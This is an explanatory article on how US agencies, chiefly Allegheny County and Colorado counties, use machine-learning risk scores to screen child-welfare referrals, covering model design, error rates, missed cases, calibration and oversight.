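# Machine-learning risk scores for triaging new social-work cases: workload, missed cases and oversight

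## What happens to a new case, and where does a risk score come in?

Some public agencies use machine learning to rank incoming social-work cases by predicted risk, so that staff can decide which to take up first, or whether to take them up at all. The ranking comes from a predictive risk model, which developers train on past records to estimate how likely a stated outcome is for a newly referred person. Staff see the estimate as a risk score, often a whole number from 1 to 20. Most of the evidence comes from child protection in the United States, where the predicted outcome is usually removal, meaning that the authorities take a child from home into foster care. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the first such tool in child welfare in August 2016. Its staff still use it, according to the *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* web page of the county's Department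 of Human Services (DHS).

A referral is a report or request that brings a person or family to an agency as a new case. At screening, the first decision on a referral, staff either screen it in, which in child protection usually leads to an investigation (a visit and enquiries), or screen it out and close it without further action. Most places that use a risk score use it to inform this decision.

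### From the phone call to the decision

Suppose a teacher in Pittsburgh calls ChildLine, Pennsylvania's state hotline, about a seven-year-old who keeps coming to school hungry and in dirty clothes. State staff take the details and sort the referral by type of allegation. This one alleges neglect but nothing that state law defines as abuse, so they pass it to the county, which decides whether anyone visits the family.

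In Allegheny County, a call screener picks up each new case. According to an April 2024 research review from the county's DHS, the screener checks the details with the caller, adds anyone else in the household and looks up the names in the county's Data Warehouse, which links records from many public services. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) reports that the screener can find earlier referrals there, as well as a child's past foster placements, adults' arrest records and contact with other county systems. Before 2016 the county already expected screeners to review all this, but it gave them little guidance on how to weigh what they found and had no way to tell whether they had looked.

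After reading the allegation and the history, the screener runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), which condenses records that the screener could have read one by one, given the time, into a score. The screener recommends screening the case in or out, and a supervisor reviews the recommendation. If the score is 18 or more and a child under 16 lives in the household, the software shows a high-risk notice instead of the number and sets the decision to "screen in" unless a supervisor decides otherwise. This kind of rule is called a default screen-in, and a decision that departs from it, or from what a score suggests, is called an override. If the county screens in the teacher's referral, an investigator from a regional office, who never sees the score, visits the home, talks to relatives and teachers, and has 60 days from the referral to finish.

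Colorado counties typically have a group do the screening. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) studied a large county where three or four teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to review the referrals received since the last meeting. Someone reads the hotline worker's account aloud, one member (usually the supervisor) looks up the score, and the team discusses the referral until everyone agrees.

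*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes a county in the western United States where a team has one hour to discuss up to four referrals, or about fifteen minutes each. The team reviews the caller's account, any earlier referrals and their outcomes, and criminal and family-court records. The lead supervisor handles any referrals the team does not reach, and on busy days decides them alone. For each referral it screens in, the team also decides whether a caseworker must meet the child within three days or five. Screening is a side duty for these workers, who do it several times a month and have varying experience of it.

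### Why agencies ration

US child-protection agencies received about 4.365 million referrals in the 2024 federal fiscal year and screened in 47.1 percent of them, down from 57.6 percent in 2017, according to Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026), a post on a child-welfare policy blog that uses federal data. Professionals who meet children through their work made 70.9 percent of the screened-in referrals in 2023, according to the Children's Bureau's *Child Maltreatment 2023*, the federal government's annual count. State laws require many of these professionals to report suspicions, and Haim and Vaithianathan think fear of liability may lead some to report every hint of trouble.

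Agencies do not have the staff to visit every family. Pennsylvania's 67 counties employ nearly 3,000 caseworkers and supervisors. The number of abuse investigations that overran the 60-day limit rose from 254 in 2021 to 661 in 2023, which the state's Department of Human Services attributed largely to staff shortages. By 2025 the number had fallen to 72. Erin Dalton, the director of Allegheny's department, told the Associated Press in 2022 that nobody should have to make 14,000 to 16,000 such decisions a year "with incredibly imperfect information".

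Still, staff close many referrals for reasons other than limited capacity. A referral may allege nothing a child-protection agency is allowed to act on, contain too little information, or belong with another service. The fall since 2017 may also have causes other than heavier workloads. Some states attribute it to central intake offices or more structured screening rules, and Child Welfare Monitor, a critic of the trend, suspects that many agencies now believe they should intervene less.

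### The referrals that a score can change

A risk score matters only where staff have a choice about what to do with a referral. In Pennsylvania, that depends on which of two legal categories the referral falls into. Child Protective Services (CPS) referrals allege abuse as the statute defines it, though in most of the country "CPS" means the whole agency. According to Child Welfare Information Gateway's *Making and Screening Reports of Child Abuse and Neglect* (2021), the county must investigate these referrals and see the child within 24 hours, or immediately if the child may need emergency custody. General Protective Services (GPS) referrals cover most neglect, as well as truancy and parents' drug use. Screeners may send these for investigation or close them, under screen-out protocols that the state has set since October 2020.

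The AFST scores both CPS and GPS referrals, but the score doesn't affect the decision in CPS cases because the county investigates all of them, as it did before the tool was introduced. The score can affect the decision in GPS cases, which are much more common. GPS made up about 82 percent of Allegheny's referrals after the tool was introduced, according to Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2023). Pennsylvania as a whole had 176,496 GPS referrals and 41,070 CPS referrals in 2024. Federal totals exclude GPS referrals, so the national screening rate doesn't cover the cases where the AFST, the best-known tool, can affect the decision.

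Screeners can decline to investigate GPS referrals, but these cases can still be serious. Rittenhouse and colleagues counted nearly 80,000 GPS referrals in Allegheny between 2010 and 2019, and screeners accepted 44 percent of them for investigation. Within three months, 5.4 percent of all GPS referrals were followed by a child's removal from home, compared with 5.3 percent of CPS referrals. An investigation of a GPS referral cannot put a parent on the state's child-abuse register, but it can end with the child in foster care. About one GPS referral in eleven included an allegation of physical maltreatment.

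Colorado has no such clear split, but its law limits how far staff can follow either a low or a high score. Grimon and Mills give two examples from social workers' training. Staff must investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the child has no history with the agency and the score is low. A child with a long history will probably score high, but staff should not investigate if the new allegation does not amount to abuse or neglect under state law.

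### Three ways to sort the rest

The oldest method is unaided judgement. Until 2016, screeners in Allegheny County could consult records but had no assessment tool. According to the county, they took up almost half of the lowest-risk referrals and closed one in four of the highest-risk ones. "Risk" here means the score that the model would have given, so the comparison assumes that the model was right and the screener wrong, even though the screener had also read the allegation.

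Most states use a checklist. The most common is Structured Decision Making (SDM), and about two thirds of them use some version of it. A worker answers a fixed set of questions about the family, the form adds or deducts points for each answer, and the total gives a level of risk. Workers can use it at several stages, from intake to the decision to close a case. They can check the sum by hand, and their answers can include what they have just learned about the family. Allegheny County DHS lists mostly practical weaknesses: the form has to be short, so it leaves things out; some items call for opinion; and busy workers fill it in wrongly. Haim and Vaithianathan add that agencies in many states use the same weights, typically without testing whether those weights fit the local population.

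A predictive risk model uses records the agency already holds, often several hundred items per family, so nobody has to fill in a form. In California, researchers compared the 7 percent of children whom one such model ranked highest with an equal number whom the SDM family risk assessment rated as very high risk. Of the model's group, 74.9 percent went into foster care, against 50.3 percent of the SDM group. The test somewhat favoured the model, because its builders had followed Allegheny's design, which predicts removal from home, and one of Allegheny's designers led the study. But the model's group also had more confirmed abuse (33.0 percent against 12.8) and more repeat referrals, so the model's advantage probably did not come only from the choice of outcome.

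The model draws on a broad range of information, but that information can be less current. The two Colorado-style tools described above use only the family's past, not the new allegation, which is one reason no agency discussed here lets the score decide alone. Staff read what the caller reported and then weigh the score against it.

### The two errors

Any method of sorting cases will sometimes go wrong, in one of two ways. Staff may investigate a family where nothing serious is wrong, or they may miss a case, meaning that they screen it out or rank it low even though serious harm was occurring or followed.

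A needless investigation brings a stranger into the home to question parents and children, and it often carries a stigma. It also takes up caseworkers' time, which another child may have needed more. Grimon and Mills cite an estimate that about 37 percent of US children go through an investigation before they turn 18. The number of needless investigations is hard to estimate. In 2024, 56.2 percent of the children whom agencies looked into had a finding of "unsubstantiated", but that can simply mean the worker could not establish what had happened. Child Welfare Monitor cites research in which an unconfirmed referral predicted later referrals almost as well as a confirmed one.

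A missed case can cost a child's life. Child Welfare Monitor describes the case of Benji, a US baby whose referral was accepted but apparently given a low priority, which allowed staff five days to see the child. Benji died a day later. In response, the state legislature passed a law, signed in April 2026, that requires the agency to check certain risk factors within 12 hours when a professional reports concern about a child aged one or younger. Cases like this bring an agency bad publicity and political pressure, while an unnecessary visit causes no comparable outcry. Haim and Vaithianathan reason that agencies facing this publicity and pressure could be expected to investigate too much.

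Most missed cases never become public. A family that staff screen out often does not know that anyone reported it. Allegheny's screeners did not learn what happened to the families whose cases they had decided, so they had little chance to improve. Grimon and Mills calculate that in California between 2014 and 2019, most children with a first confirmed finding of maltreatment had been the subject of an earlier referral that nobody investigated. This suggests that missed cases may be common, but it does not prove that the earlier decisions were wrong, because the harm may have begun later.

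Suppose an agency receives 100 referrals and can investigate 44. Ten of the children are in serious danger, and the investigations reach seven of them. The agency has then missed three children and carried out 37 unnecessary investigations. More investigators would find more of the missed children but would also carry out more unnecessary investigations. A better ranking could reduce both errors by replacing an unnecessary investigation with one that reaches a missed child, without increasing the total. Trials can test whether real risk scores do this.

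### Other services, and where the tools are in use

Other services have this problem too. Adult-safeguarding teams choose which concerns about neglected or exploited adults to look into, homelessness services rank people for too few homes, and hospital social workers identify patients who will need help when they leave. Research has concentrated on child protection largely because of its records. From 1995 the US federal government helped states pay for electronic case-management systems, and *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2020) traces the growth of statistical risk tools to the data in those systems. The systems also record what happened to each child afterwards, and training a model requires those outcomes.

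Even there, few agencies use a predictive risk model. StateScoop's *Why don't more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?* reported that, of the 21 child-welfare agencies at a federal meeting in December 2025, only those from California, Colorado, Oregon and Pennsylvania had counties that used one, although Oregon dropped its own statewide screening model in 2022. The users are Allegheny and Northampton counties in Pennsylvania, and Arapahoe, Douglas and Larimer counties in Colorado. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) describes a randomised trial in Northampton in which supervisors saw the score beside the ordinary case records. In Los Angeles County, a model has helped managers supervise high-risk investigations that are already open since 2021, but it plays no part in hotline screening, according to the county's child-welfare department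 (LA DCFS, 2026).

The federal government wants more agencies to use these models. *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools*, a March 2026 brief from the Administration for Children and Families, promotes them to agencies across the country. In May, the government offered states $6 million for predictive child-welfare systems, StateScoop reported. Idaho had planned to start a pilot in January 2026.

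## How does a model turn records into a risk score?

Developers build a predictive risk model from an agency's old cases. They choose an outcome that the records show, usually removal within two years, and collect referrals from long enough ago to know whether it happened. They describe each child on those referrals with several hundred numbers, and a statistical method finds the weights that best connect the numbers to the outcome. When a new referral arrives, software works out the same numbers for that family, applies the weights to get a probability, and places it in one of twenty numbered bands. Staff see the band number. If the household has several children, the agency uses the highest band number among them.

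### Choosing what to predict

Agencies want to know which children will come to serious harm, but no database records that reliably. Developers therefore need a stand-in outcome that is serious but common enough to model. Deaths are too rare, but removal from the home meets both conditions. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) also defends removal as reasonably independent of the agency, because a judge decides and the parents, the child and the county all have lawyers. This is only partly convincing, because judges rule only on the families whom caseworkers bring to court, so any bias in that choice ends up in the training data.

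The AFST originally predicted two outcomes. One model estimated the chance of removal within two years if the county screened the referral in. Another estimated the chance of re-referral, meaning a later referral about the same child, within two years if the county screened it out. The screener saw only the highest score from either model for any child in the referral. Allegheny County DHS gives the example of an older child who scored 12 for removal and 15 for re-referral, and a younger one who scored 7 and 11. The screener saw 15, which predicted another report rather than foster care.

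The county dropped the re-referral model in November 2018 for three reasons. First, screeners often felt that cases with high re-referral scores did not need an investigation. A child whose parents are fighting over custody, for example, may be reported repeatedly without being in much danger. Second, Black children are more over-represented among incoming referrals than at any later stage, so a model that predicts referrals tends to give them higher scores. Third, the researchers compared the scores with injury records from Pittsburgh's children's hospital and found that the re-referral model added nothing to the removal model. This third reason is probably the strongest, because the hospital's records come from outside the child-protection system.

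### Turning case files into numbers

For the AFST's second version, the researchers started with 82,211 child-referrals from April 2010 to July 2014. A child-referral is one child on one referral, so a call about three siblings counts three times. They tracked what happened until the end of July 2016, so even the latest cases had two years of follow-up. They kept only the 45,801 child-referrals that the county had screened in, because the model is meant to estimate the chance of removal if the county investigates. They therefore fitted the model to families whom screeners had already picked out, while the county uses it on everyone who is the subject of a call. If the screened-out families differ in ways that the records do not show, the model's weights may suit them less well.

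Each child-referral had 451 features. A feature is a single number about the case, often 1 for yes and 0 for no, and sometimes a count or a percentage. Many of the AFST's features count earlier events within a fixed period, such as the number of referrals about the child in the past 90, 365 or 548 days. Others cover:

- months that a parent spent in the county jail in the past year
- juvenile probation
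- the mother's age, education and marital status when the child was born
- whether Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, paid for the birth
- whether the referral came in during the morning

The software calculates many of these separately for the child, other children, parents and the alleged perpetrator. Someone who is both a parent and the alleged perpetrator counts in both roles.

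The model does not use race as a feature. The county says that including race did not improve accuracy, but acknowledges that other features, such as criminal history, are correlated with it. Critics also object to features closely tied to poverty or disability.

Missing data can also change a child's score, because the AFST sets a feature to zero when the data behind it are missing and often has an extra feature to mark the gap. For example, one feature in the second version is whether the father's education is missing from the birth record.

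Before fitting the model, the researchers set aside 30 percent of the child-referrals to test it on. In the first version, they had kept each child in either the training data or the test data, but had let siblings be split between the two. Siblings share parents and much of their history, so the test was too easy and the first published accuracy figures were too high. For the second version, the researchers kept all the children on a referral in the same set.

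### Fitting the weights

The first AFST used logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. It gives each feature a weight and adds up the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Here p is the probability of removal, x₁ to xₖ are the child's features, and b₁ to bₖ are their weights. The starting value, b₀, applies to a child whose features are all zero. The left-hand side is the log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that removal happens divided by the chance that it does not. If z stands for the sum on the right, a second formula turns it back into a probability:

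p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

An invented model might score the seven-year-old from the Pittsburgh teacher's call by starting at −3. If the child had no history, the probability of removal would be just under 5 percent. But the records show two earlier referrals, which add 0.8, and the county's earlier removal of a sibling, which adds 1.1. The sum is −3 + 0.8 + 1.1 = −1.1, which converts to a probability of 1 / (1 + e^1.1), or about 25 percent.

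The same weight can shift the probability by different amounts. For a child with no earlier referrals, the sibling's removal would raise it from about 5 percent to 13 percent. For this child, whose earlier referrals would already put it at 10 percent, the removal raises it to 25 percent.

To find the weights, a computer searches for the values that make the known outcomes most probable. With hundreds of features, some will match the outcomes in the training data by accident, and their weights will then be misleading for new families. LASSO (least absolute shrinkage and selection operator) reduces this problem by adding a penalty for large weights. In a logistic regression, it chooses the weights that minimise:

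−(1/n) Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + λ Σⱼ |bⱼ|

In this formula, n is the number of child-referrals, and yᵢ is 1 if removal followed child-referral i and 0 otherwise. The first part measures error, and grows quickly when the model gives a low probability to the outcome that occurred. The second part adds up the sizes of the weights, ignoring their signs, and multiplies the total by λ. If λ is zero, the result is ordinary logistic regression. As λ rises, the weights shrink, and a feature that does too little to reduce the error gets a weight of exactly zero, which removes it from the model.

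The AFST's developers chose λ by cross-validation. They divided the training data into ten parts, fitted the model on nine, checked it on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had served as the check. LASSO kept 126 of the 451 features. The dropped features may still be relevant. For instance, referrals in the past 365 days and referrals in the past 548 days overlap heavily, so once one is in the model, the other may add little. A positive weight also does not mean that a feature causes removals.

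The researchers also tried random forest and XGBoost, two methods that combine hundreds of decision trees. They compared the methods by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen case with the outcome above a randomly chosen case without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. LASSO and both tree methods scored about 0.76, and ordinary logistic regression scored 0.64. The county chose LASSO partly because a list of weights is easier to install and debug than a long sequence of trees. The Colorado developers also chose LASSO, because it ran faster.

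### From a probability to a score

The software then sorts the predictions into bands. In Allegheny, each score from 1 to 20 covers 5 percent of child-referrals, so a 20 means that a child's predicted risk is in the top 5 percent. Because the score is a rank, a one-point increase does not always mean the same increase in risk. Grimon and Mills report that in Colorado, the screen showed a probability of removal of less than 0.5 percent for a score of 1, 14 percent for a 15 and 48 percent for a 20. The invented seven-year-old, at 25 percent, would probably score from 16 to 19. Social workers could see these probabilities in a corner of the screen, but seem to have used only the score in their discussions.

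The number of bands is a design choice. Los Angeles County's model for open investigations gives the top score of 10 to the tenth of investigations with the highest predicted risk. According to LA DCFS's *Report Addendum No.1* (2026), an investigation gets closer supervision if the referral scores 10 and involves a child aged 10 or younger.

Both the AFST and the Colorado model score each child separately. Allegheny's screeners see only the household's highest score, while the Colorado screen lists every child's score and shows the highest most prominently. Using the highest score for the household makes high scores more common among referrals than among children. Scores of 18 to 20 cover 15 percent of child-referrals, but about 24 percent of Allegheny's referrals met the conditions for the high-risk notice when the AFST's second version came into use. One high-scoring child is enough to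 put a household in that group, and a large family is more likely to include one.

Some families get no score because the county decided to run the AFST only when it has more than basic details, such as age, gender and address, about at least one person on the referral. In April 2017, about 10 percent of referrals did not meet that condition, and screeners assessed them as they had before the tool was introduced.

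A family's score can also change when nothing about the family has changed. Pennsylvania requires the county to erase old reports after a set time, which can be as little as one year and 120 days for an unfounded report, and the scoring software can then no longer count them. The scoring software can also miss part of a person's history if the Data Warehouse holds that person under two identities that the matching software has failed to connect.

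### How the Allegheny tool has changed

The first version used child-welfare, jail, juvenile-probation, behavioural-health and public-benefit records. The second, which replaced it in November 2018, dropped the benefit records and most of the behavioural-health records. Behavioural-health services had changed how they defined and grouped diagnoses, so some features became much more or less common than in the data used to fit the weights. The benefit records had also changed. A weight fitted to the old meaning of a code can produce a wrong score when that meaning changes, and analysts had to find such changes by hand. By 2019 the county was developing software to detect them automatically.

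The researchers had trained the model on finished records, but a screener runs it on a live referral while some of the details are still in temporary tables. Some features initially used the finished tables, which did not yet contain the data for a new call.

The second version added birth records and, at the screeners' request, the type of allegation in the current referral. The county had left the allegation out of the first version because it thought that the model was best at estimating long-term risk and that screeners could judge the new allegation themselves. The county agreed to add it because including it made staff more confident in the score.

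The county also revised its default screen-in rule. The first version labelled some referrals "mandatory screen-ins", although supervisors could override the label. The county based the threshold on the removal score alone and set it to catch as many children as possible who were at higher risk of death or near-fatal injury from abuse. The second version introduced the high-risk notice for scores of 18 or more, and supervisors must give a written reason to screen out such a case. The county says it let staff override the default because it worried about giving the score too much power.

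A low-risk notice at first recommended screening out referrals with no child under 12 and a highest score below 11. Only about 4 percent of referrals met those conditions. Screeners saw an ordinary score, on a bar running from green to red, for the remaining 72 percent.

The third version, introduced in July 2019, uses child-protection history, involvement with the courts, jail and other county systems, and birth records to predict removal within two years. The county has since changed the cut-offs for the low-risk notice, which now covers scores up to 12. Rittenhouse and colleagues describe the third version as the most recent in an article accepted in May 2026, so the county appears to have used it for about seven years, compared with just over two for the first version. Changes in the records caused problems for the first version, so the current version's age is a reason to keep checking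 its inputs.

### The Colorado model and a first report of abuse

The Colorado model that Grimon and Mills studied came from the same research group as the AFST and predicts the same outcome. Its developers trained it on about 500,000 child-referrals from 2010 to 2014, from the county in the trial and others across the state. That is more than ten times as many as the AFST's second version used, but the Colorado data cover less of each family's life. The model's several hundred features describe demographics (excluding race, ethnicity and disability), the household's past contact with child protection, and some dealings with other social services. Most of its predictive power comes from the child-protection history. Grimon and Mills report that it ranks children slightly better than the AFST does, which they attribute to the larger training sample.

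The developers included past allegations but not the current one. The invented model above also has no feature for the current allegation, so a child with no recorded history stays at −3, a probability of just under 5 percent, whether the caller reports a missed dental appointment or a rape. A first report of grave abuse can therefore get a low score even when the calculation is correct, as in the sexual-abuse example from the social workers' training.

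Hospital records suggest that the problem extends beyond rare cases. Children with above-median scores visit emergency rooms more often over the long run, but around the time of a referral, visits by lower-scoring children rise to a similar level. Grimon and Mills take this as a sign that the score could help, because it gives staff information about long-term risk when the two groups look alike. The similarity is also a reason not to treat a low score as evidence that a child is safe now.

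The AFST's design reduces this problem but does not remove it. Families get no score if the county holds only basic details about them, so staff cannot mistake an empty file for low risk. Since the second version, the model has also used the type of allegation, but only as a category, such as "physical maltreatment" or "caregiver substance abuse". It does not use the caller's description, which might be of a single slap or of repeated beatings.

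### Language models and referral text

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can process that description directly, but no child-protection agency appears to use one to rank new referrals. The nearest case is the Office of Refugee Resettlement, the US federal office responsible for migrant children who arrive without a parent. It often receives hundreds of "notices of concern" a day about the safety of children who have left its care, and it has a backlog because the team that reviews them is short of staff.

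In June 2024 the office began work on a tool to help. According to *Triaging Notice of Concern Submissions*, an entry in the US health department's 2024 list of AI projects, commercial language models would turn each notice into structured fields and recommend which ones staff should review first. Staff would still make the decisions. The developers wrote instructions for existing models rather than training or fine-tuning one on past cases. They tested them on made-up notices, and users then tried the tool on real ones. The recommendations therefore depend on the instructions and on what the language model already contains, whereas the AFST's scores are fitted to a recorded outcome such as removal.

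The 2024 entry described the tool as still in development, and the ranking may never have been used. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'* compared that entry with a very similar one in the 2025 list, which has a different title. The 2025 entry covers extracting information from the notices and checking that they are complete, but does not mention setting priorities.

The UK's Disclosure and Barring Service decides whom to bar from working with children or vulnerable adults. It now adds an AI-written summary to every referral it receives, about 1,200 a month. Illingworth (2026), in *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children*, points out that the service has published no accuracy figure. The summaries do not rank the cases, but caseworkers read them before the evidence, so an omission could affect how they see a case.

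Older research on predicting outcomes from case notes was discouraging. In *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare*, Moon, Saxena and colleagues (2024) tried to predict which children from 277 families at an agency in the US Midwest would not return to their birth parents. They used topic modelling, an older technique that sorts text into themes by the words that tend to occur together. Their best model using only the notes identified 35.7 percent of those cases, while one based on standard risk questionnaires identified 16.7 percent, below the 20 percent expected from random guessing. The sample was small and the families were already receiving services, so the result is weak evidence of how a current language model would rank new referrals. Later work found that language models could identify whether an investigation summary described a substance-use problem about as well as human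 experts could, but that task is easier because the answer is already in the text.

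## How many serious cases would the ranking miss?

Even a model that ranks children well will place some of those in most danger low on the list. The number it misses depends on how well it ranks cases, how common the outcome is, and how far down the list staff can go. Accuracy tests measure the model alone, as though staff took the highest scores first without reading what the caller had said.

An AUC summarises the whole ranking, so it doesn't show how many serious cases an agency would miss. To estimate that, the agency has to pick a cut-off and flag every child above it. Sensitivity is the share of children with the outcome whom the model flags; the rest are missed. Precision is the share of flagged children who go on to have the outcome. Specificity is the share of children without the outcome whom the model does not flag. Calibration is how closely the predicted probabilities match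 the actual rates. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 children a 14 percent chance of removal, about 14 of them should enter foster care.

Any one of these measures can mislead on its own. *Medicaid claims alone have high sensitivity but low specificity* describes a US model for identifying abuse and neglect in children aged 10 and under from health-insurance claims. Its sensitivity was 98.5 percent, but its specificity was 9.5 percent, so it also flagged about nine in ten of the children without the outcome. Its AUC was only 0.62. Accuracy is an even worse guide, because if 3.5 percent of children enter foster care, a model that flags nobody is right 96.5 percent of the time.

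### A worked example

Suppose an agency receives referrals for 10,000 children, and 350 of them enter foster care within two years. The agency's model has an AUC of 0.76, like the Colorado model and the second version of the AFST. The agency flags the fifth of children with the highest scores, or 2,000 children.

Two models with the same AUC can differ at the top of the list, so the calculation needs an assumption about how the estimates spread out. A common one is that they follow a normal distribution among the children who enter foster care, and another with the same spread but a lower average among those who do not. If d is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, then:

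AUC = Φ(d / √2)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The √2 appears because the AUC compares one random child from each group, and the difference between two such draws varies more than either draw does. An AUC of 0.76 gives a d of almost exactly 1. The cut-off t that flags a fifth of all children then has to satisfy:

0.965 × [1 − Φ(t)] + 0.035 × [1 − Φ(t − d)] = 0.20

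The solution is t ≈ 0.89. The share of the foster-care group above this threshold is 1 − Φ(−0.11), or about 55 percent, so the agency flags roughly 190 of the 350 children and misses about 160. Of the 2,000 it flags, about nine in ten do not enter foster care during the two years.

Picking 2,000 children at random would find only 70 of the 350, so the model is much better than chance. Most of its false alarms are unavoidable when 2,000 children are flagged, because even a perfect ranking would include 1,650 who do not enter foster care. The 160 misses are all due to the model's errors, since a perfect ranking would place all 350 children in the top fifth.

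Flagging more children reduces the misses, but each extra visit finds less:

| Children flagged | Removals caught | Removals missed | Share of flagged children later removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (5%) | 85 | 265 | 17% |
| 2,000 (20%) | 190 | 160 | 10% |
| 3,000 (30%) | 235 | 115 | 8% |
| 4,700 (47%) | 285 | 65 | 6% |

The Colorado county in the trial screens in about 30 percent of referrals, compared with about 47 percent for US agencies as a whole. An agency that investigated the highest-scoring 47 percent of referrals would still miss nearly one in five of the children who later entered foster care. To catch nine in ten, it would have to flag about 62 percent of everyone referred.

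### What Allegheny's test found

Allegheny County DHS published the same kind of figures for the AFST's second version. On referrals that the developers had held back for testing, the rule behind the high-risk notice flagged 23.8 percent and caught 53.7 percent of those that ended in a removal. That is close to the sensitivity in the worked example. Precision was far higher, at 47.6 percent. (The text of the same document gives slightly different figures, 55 and 43 percent.)

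The difference in precision comes from the sample. The test used only referrals that screeners had already accepted, and the published figures imply that about 21 percent of these ended in removal, compared with 3.5 percent in the example. If we put 21 percent in the formula and assume two normal distributions, we get a sensitivity of 51 percent and a precision of 45 percent, so the assumption seems a fair approximation.

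The low-risk notice also missed some serious cases. It covered 4.1 percent of the test referrals, and 7.6 percent of those ended in a removal within two years. These cases made up only 1.5 percent of all the removals, but the screen would have recommended closing every one of them.

Comparisons with the AFST depend on which AUC is used for it. The Medicaid study still uses 0.78, in line with the county's first, overstated figures. Grimon and Mills rate the Colorado model as slightly better than the AFST because they use 0.72, from an internal county document. The Colorado model has no advantage over the 0.76 that the county published for the AFST's second version.

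### The English study of 2020

The most discouraging test comes from England, where the research organisation What Works for Children's Social Care built models with four local authorities to predict eight outcomes. One was whether, after staff closed a child's case, the child would come back within a year and then need a child protection plan (a formal plan to keep a child safe) or go into care. *Machine learning in children's services* (Clayton, Sanders and colleagues, 2021) reports that seven of the outcomes each occurred in between 2 and 7 percent of cases, and the eighth in 17 percent.

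None of the 24 models met the success threshold the researchers had set in advance, an average precision above 0.65. Average precision is the mean of the precision values at each point in the ranked list where a child with the outcome appears. A random order scores about the same as the outcome's frequency, which here ranged from 0.02 to 0.17. Community Care's *‘No evidence’ machine learning works well in children’s social care, study finds* reports that the models missed four in five at-risk children on average, and that six in ten of their flags were wrong. The councils supplied three to seven years of records, including text from social workers' reports. Adding the text improved some models and made others worse.

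The American tools now in use would probably miss the 0.65 threshold too. The model in the worked example would score only about 0.13, and one with Allegheny's AUC and its 21 percent removal rate would score about 0.48. The researchers nevertheless considered 0.65 too low for using a model in practice. The English models also did badly on AUC, a more forgiving measure, with only ten of the 24 above 0.65.

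The data may be part of the reason. Clayton and colleagues thought that more cases might improve just over half of the models, but that adding older records probably would not help. Michael Sanders, one of the researchers, told Community Care that changes in systems, practice and staff make written records an unstable basis for prediction. The study is good evidence against those models, but the researchers did not claim to settle whether machine learning could ever work in children's social care.

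Later American results are better. Haim and Vaithianathan report an AUC of 0.762 for a model like Colorado's, trained on 221,519 child-referrals. In their county's records from 2020 to 2023, the score also predicted removal better than the screening teams' decisions did. That comparison is a little unfair to the teams, because their job is to decide whether an allegation meets the legal standard for a visit, not to forecast who will be in foster care two years later.

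### Are the probabilities right?

A model can rank children correctly and still give them the wrong probabilities. The probabilities on the Colorado screen, such as 14 percent for a score of 15 and 48 percent for a score of 20, look too high, because only about 3.5 percent of the trial's control group, whose scores staff could not see, entered foster care.

If each score covers 5 percent of children, those numbers are inconsistent. Scores 15 to 19 each have a removal rate of at least 14 percent, so together they should add at least 3.5 percentage points to the overall rate. A score of 20 should add another 2.4, for a total of at least 5.9 percent before counting children who scored below 15.

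Short follow-up could explain some of the gap, because the screen showed the chance of removal within two years and the trial lasted 17 months. During that time, 2.2 percent of all children in the trial entered foster care. The 3.5 percent figure appears to cover a longer period, since the same count also shows a much higher rate of re-referral (61 percent of the control group, against 42 percent of all children during the trial). Some removals may still have happened after that longer period.

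Haim and Vaithianathan's data may not rule this explanation out. They looked for removals within 720 days and found them for 1.7 percent of children where the team had not used the score and 2.1 percent where it had, although the average score was an unremarkable 11. But the county introduced the tool in December 2021 and the referral records end in September 2023, less than 720 days later. Unless the removal records continue past that date, none of these children had the full follow-up.

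Exclusions probably matter as well. In both counties, hotline staff send the most urgent cases straight to a caseworker, so the children most likely to enter foster care often don't reach a screening team. About 9 percent of calls in the Colorado trial had no score, some for this reason and others because they came in outside normal hours. Grimon and Mills left out several other groups, such as children with a household member already in the trial. They also counted each child only once, at the first scored referral. The training data included each child once per referral, which gives more weight to families with long histories and high scores.

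The final sample included 4,681 of the 7,723 children referred during the trial. About one in ten of the excluded children would have had to enter foster care for the rate among all referred children to reach 5.9 percent. That is nearly three times the control group's rate. It is plausible for emergencies, but most of the excluded children had a score and many were ordinary cases. Exclusions and follow-up together might close the gap, but only if both had large effects.

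Another possible explanation is that the training data end in 2014. If agencies now remove fewer children in similar circumstances, every predicted probability will be too high even though the ranking is still right. The Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Methodology* (2020) reports that a similar tool in Colorado was well calibrated across groups by race, age and gender, but a check made during development cannot detect later changes.

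Poor calibration has little effect on the number of missed cases as long as staff use only the ranking, because sensitivity at a given cut-off depends only on the order of the cases. It matters more if a manager uses the probabilities to choose the cut-off, because the manager would expect the flagged group to contain more future removals than it does.

### The children nobody investigated

All these figures share a weakness known as the selective-labels problem, which is that the agency's own decisions determine which outcomes appear in its records. A child is very unlikely to enter foster care if nobody visits the family. If a screener closes the case of a child in danger and no one reports the family again, the database shows the same result as for a child who was safe.

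Developers can train a model on all referrals and accept that some dangerous cases are mislabeled, or train it only on the referrals that staff investigated, as Allegheny did. Oregon's model likewise estimated the chance of removal if staff assigned the report for investigation, according to Oregon DHS's *Safety at Screening Tool* (2019). Training only on investigated referrals avoids the false labels but can distort the predicted probabilities.

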